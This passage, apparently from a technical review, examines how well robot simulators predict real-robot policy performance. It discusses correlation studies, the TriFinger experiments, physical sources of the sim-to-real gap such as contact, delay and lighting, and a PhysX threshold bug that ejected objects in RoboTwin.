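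That result covers only four policies, so a random ordering would match perfectly one time in 24. Two of the four scored 5.0% and 3.4% in the simulator, and with about 1,200 rollouts each, the margin of error on that difference is about as large as the difference itself. The Pearson correlation was lower, at 0.68. RoboArena uses Elo ratings, which measure policies only relative to one another, so the comparison can't show whether 28% in RoboLab corresponds to 28% on a physical robot.

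*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a video of a real scene into a simulated copy, and compares success rates in simulation with those on real robots. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, it reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. PolaRiS, an earlier system for copying scenes, had an average correlation more than 0.59 lower in the same test. However, PolaRiS is designed for policies lightly fine-tuned on its simulated data, and the test included no such fine-tuning. Each task had only three to five policies, so the correlations for individual tasks are rough.

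They also fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 on simulated demonstrations from one copied scene. The table gives success rates in per cent, first in the simulator and then on the robot.

| Policy | 13 tasks with simulated demonstrations | 7 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 adapted to DROID, no simulated data | 30 → 28 | 37 → 26 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on simulated data | 51 → 45 | 45 → 29 |
| π0.5 adapted to DROID, fine-tuned on simulated data | 61 → 46 | 33 → 26 |

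The simulator never reversed the ranking of two policies that performed differently on the robot, but it overestimated the benefit of training in simulation. Across the 13 tasks, the largest improvement was 31 points in simulation and 18 on the robot.

A raw simulated success rate can be higher or lower than the real one, and only real trials show which. *DREAM* (2026) reports lower success rates in its reconstructed scenes than on the robot, but the simulated results still ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which replaces the physics engine with a learned model, scores were slightly higher than on the robot and still correlated strongly with the real ones.

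Even similar scores can come from different behaviour. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot succeeded smoothly on the first try, while in simulation the policy could recover from errors by retrying. A failed attempt is harder to recover from in precise tasks, and simulated and real scores agreed less on those tasks. The correlation between the scores was 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.84 overall.

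Comparisons with more policies are more convincing. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and a later audit compared simulated and real success rates for eight models. The Spearman correlation was 0.81, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance less than once in 40 times. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a learned simulator, and its ranking closely matched RoboArena's ranking from real robots. The correlation with the real results improved with more trials.

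### Suites that compare learning methods

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulators that copy a real scene from suites such as LIBERO. A copied scene is meant to show how well a finished policy will do in the real one. LIBERO compares learning algorithms that train on the same fixed data, as do D4RL and Robomimic.

A Robomimic policy is trained on simulated objects and images, so running it on a real arm would mostly test how well it handles unfamiliar ones. It is more relevant to test whether the method that performs best on simulated demonstrations also performs best on real ones, which requires recording new demonstrations and training new policies. Repeating Robomimic's comparison of six methods on three physical tasks, with three seeds per method on each task and 30 rollouts per seed, would take 1,620 rollouts, whereas Mandlekar and colleagues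 reported 150. For most of D4RL's locomotion tasks, there is no real robot to compare with.

There is much less evidence about rankings of learning methods than about rankings of finished policies. The TriFinger results are the most direct evidence, and they show that the simulated ranking only partly held on physical robots. *WorldComposer* (2026) ran four kinds of policy, including ACT and Diffusion Policy, in simulated and real versions of three tasks, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between the simulated and real results. That supports using its scenes to compare policies trained with those methods, but it doesn't show that a ranking from Robomimic's data would hold on physical robots.

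Cui and colleagues offer better evidence that lessons from a simulator can carry over to real robots even when the simulator does not try to copy a particular place. They built EgoGym partly because validation loss had been a poor guide to real performance. It generates varied scenes and gives up realistic images for speed. An evaluator who had not seen the simulated results tested four checkpoints of a grasping policy in 250 runs on a real robot, and the success rates agreed well with those from EgoGym. With so few checkpoints and runs, this is suggestive at most.

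They also used EgoGym to find out why policies failed. One checkpoint often grasped an object without lifting it far enough. They found that the training data contained many moments after a grasp when the hand barely moved. They removed these, and the next checkpoint did better in both the simulator and the real world. A simulator can help diagnose failures even if its success rates are wrong, provided that policies fail in it for the same reasons as on the robot.

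### Physical causes of the gap

**Contact and friction** are the hardest part to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, explains that simulators usually treat objects as rigid, simplify their shapes, and leave out much of how materials give, grip and rebound. For the TriFinger, which has soft fingertips, delay and sensor noise did not account for the whole gap between simulated and real results. Gürtler and colleagues concluded that contact and the bending of fingertips and arms probably caused the rest.

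Simulated contact can also make a task too easy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a tight insertion in which softly simulated parts slide together where real ones would jam. MuJoCo, the engine behind Robomimic, uses such soft contacts. They may have contributed to the gap on Tool Hang, where the robot has to insert a hook into a base, but nobody has measured by how much.

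**Delay** means that a robot acts on old information. On the TriFinger, the cube's position reaches the policy 100 to 200 milliseconds after the cameras record it. The policy chooses 50 actions a second, so the position can be five to ten actions out of date. Gürtler and colleagues found that simulating this delay during the expert's training made its behaviour transfer better to the real robot. Policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation also tended to produce rapidly oscillating motor commands, which worked poorly on the robot and wore it out faster, until the training penalised such commands.

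In the TriFinger experiment, success fell only slowly as Gürtler and colleagues raised the sensor noise in their simulator to twice the level of the real robot.

**Lighting** was also a minor problem in one of the few direct tests on hardware, the comparison of SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. Changes to light, blur and contrast were nearly always the least harmful to policies on the physical arm, while unfamiliar objects were the most harmful. SIMPLER greatly overestimated the harm from changes in appearance. Sensitivity to lighting varies between policies, though. In RoboLab's simulated tests on two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under every lighting change, while the older π0 succeeded 70% of the time in dim light and 0% with strong shadows or overexposure.

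**Resets** are instant in a simulator, which can put every object in any position. On a physical robot, a person or a machine has to move the objects. The TriFinger experts had trouble retrieving a cube that was touching the barrier, so between episodes a scripted movement pushed it towards the middle. The tests on the physical robot therefore avoided some of the hardest starting positions.

Simulated resets can be faulty too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states put objects partly inside the floor or table, by as much as 37.7 mm. The physics engine pushes the objects out before the policy acts, and the effect on scores was negligible.

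Other errors in physics engines are more serious. In one RoboTwin task, a policy has to put a can in a basket. Zhou and colleagues recorded rollouts in which the policy placed the can correctly, but the can then shot out of the basket, in one case at 22 metres per second. The benchmark scored these rollouts as failures.

They traced this to a single threshold in PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. PhysX calculates the distance between two objects using small triangles, and discards any that fall below the threshold as too thin to be reliable. The threshold was too high for the small pieces that make up a thin basket wall, so PhysX sometimes calculated that the can and the wall overlapped, typically by 21.5 mm, when they were not touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

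With the lower cut-off from a later version of PhysX, the LingBot-VA policy succeeded in 98 of 100 rollouts on five container tasks, up from 89, and no object shot out. Its score on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The repair also changed the ranking of five models. A policy called HyVLA ranked first in the original engine, but the order in the repaired engine matched the order on a real robot. The differences at the top are small, however, and HyVLA also succeeded in 98% of a larger set of rollouts in the repaired engine.

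These ejections are much rarer in MuJoCo, which removes an overlap gradually. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can so that it actually overlapped the basket, PhysX ejected it in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. They found similar artefacts in 7 of 700 rollouts on LIBERO and RoboCasa, which both run on MuJoCo. Robomimic and D4RL's locomotion tasks use the same engine and probably have few such failures, although the audit included neither.
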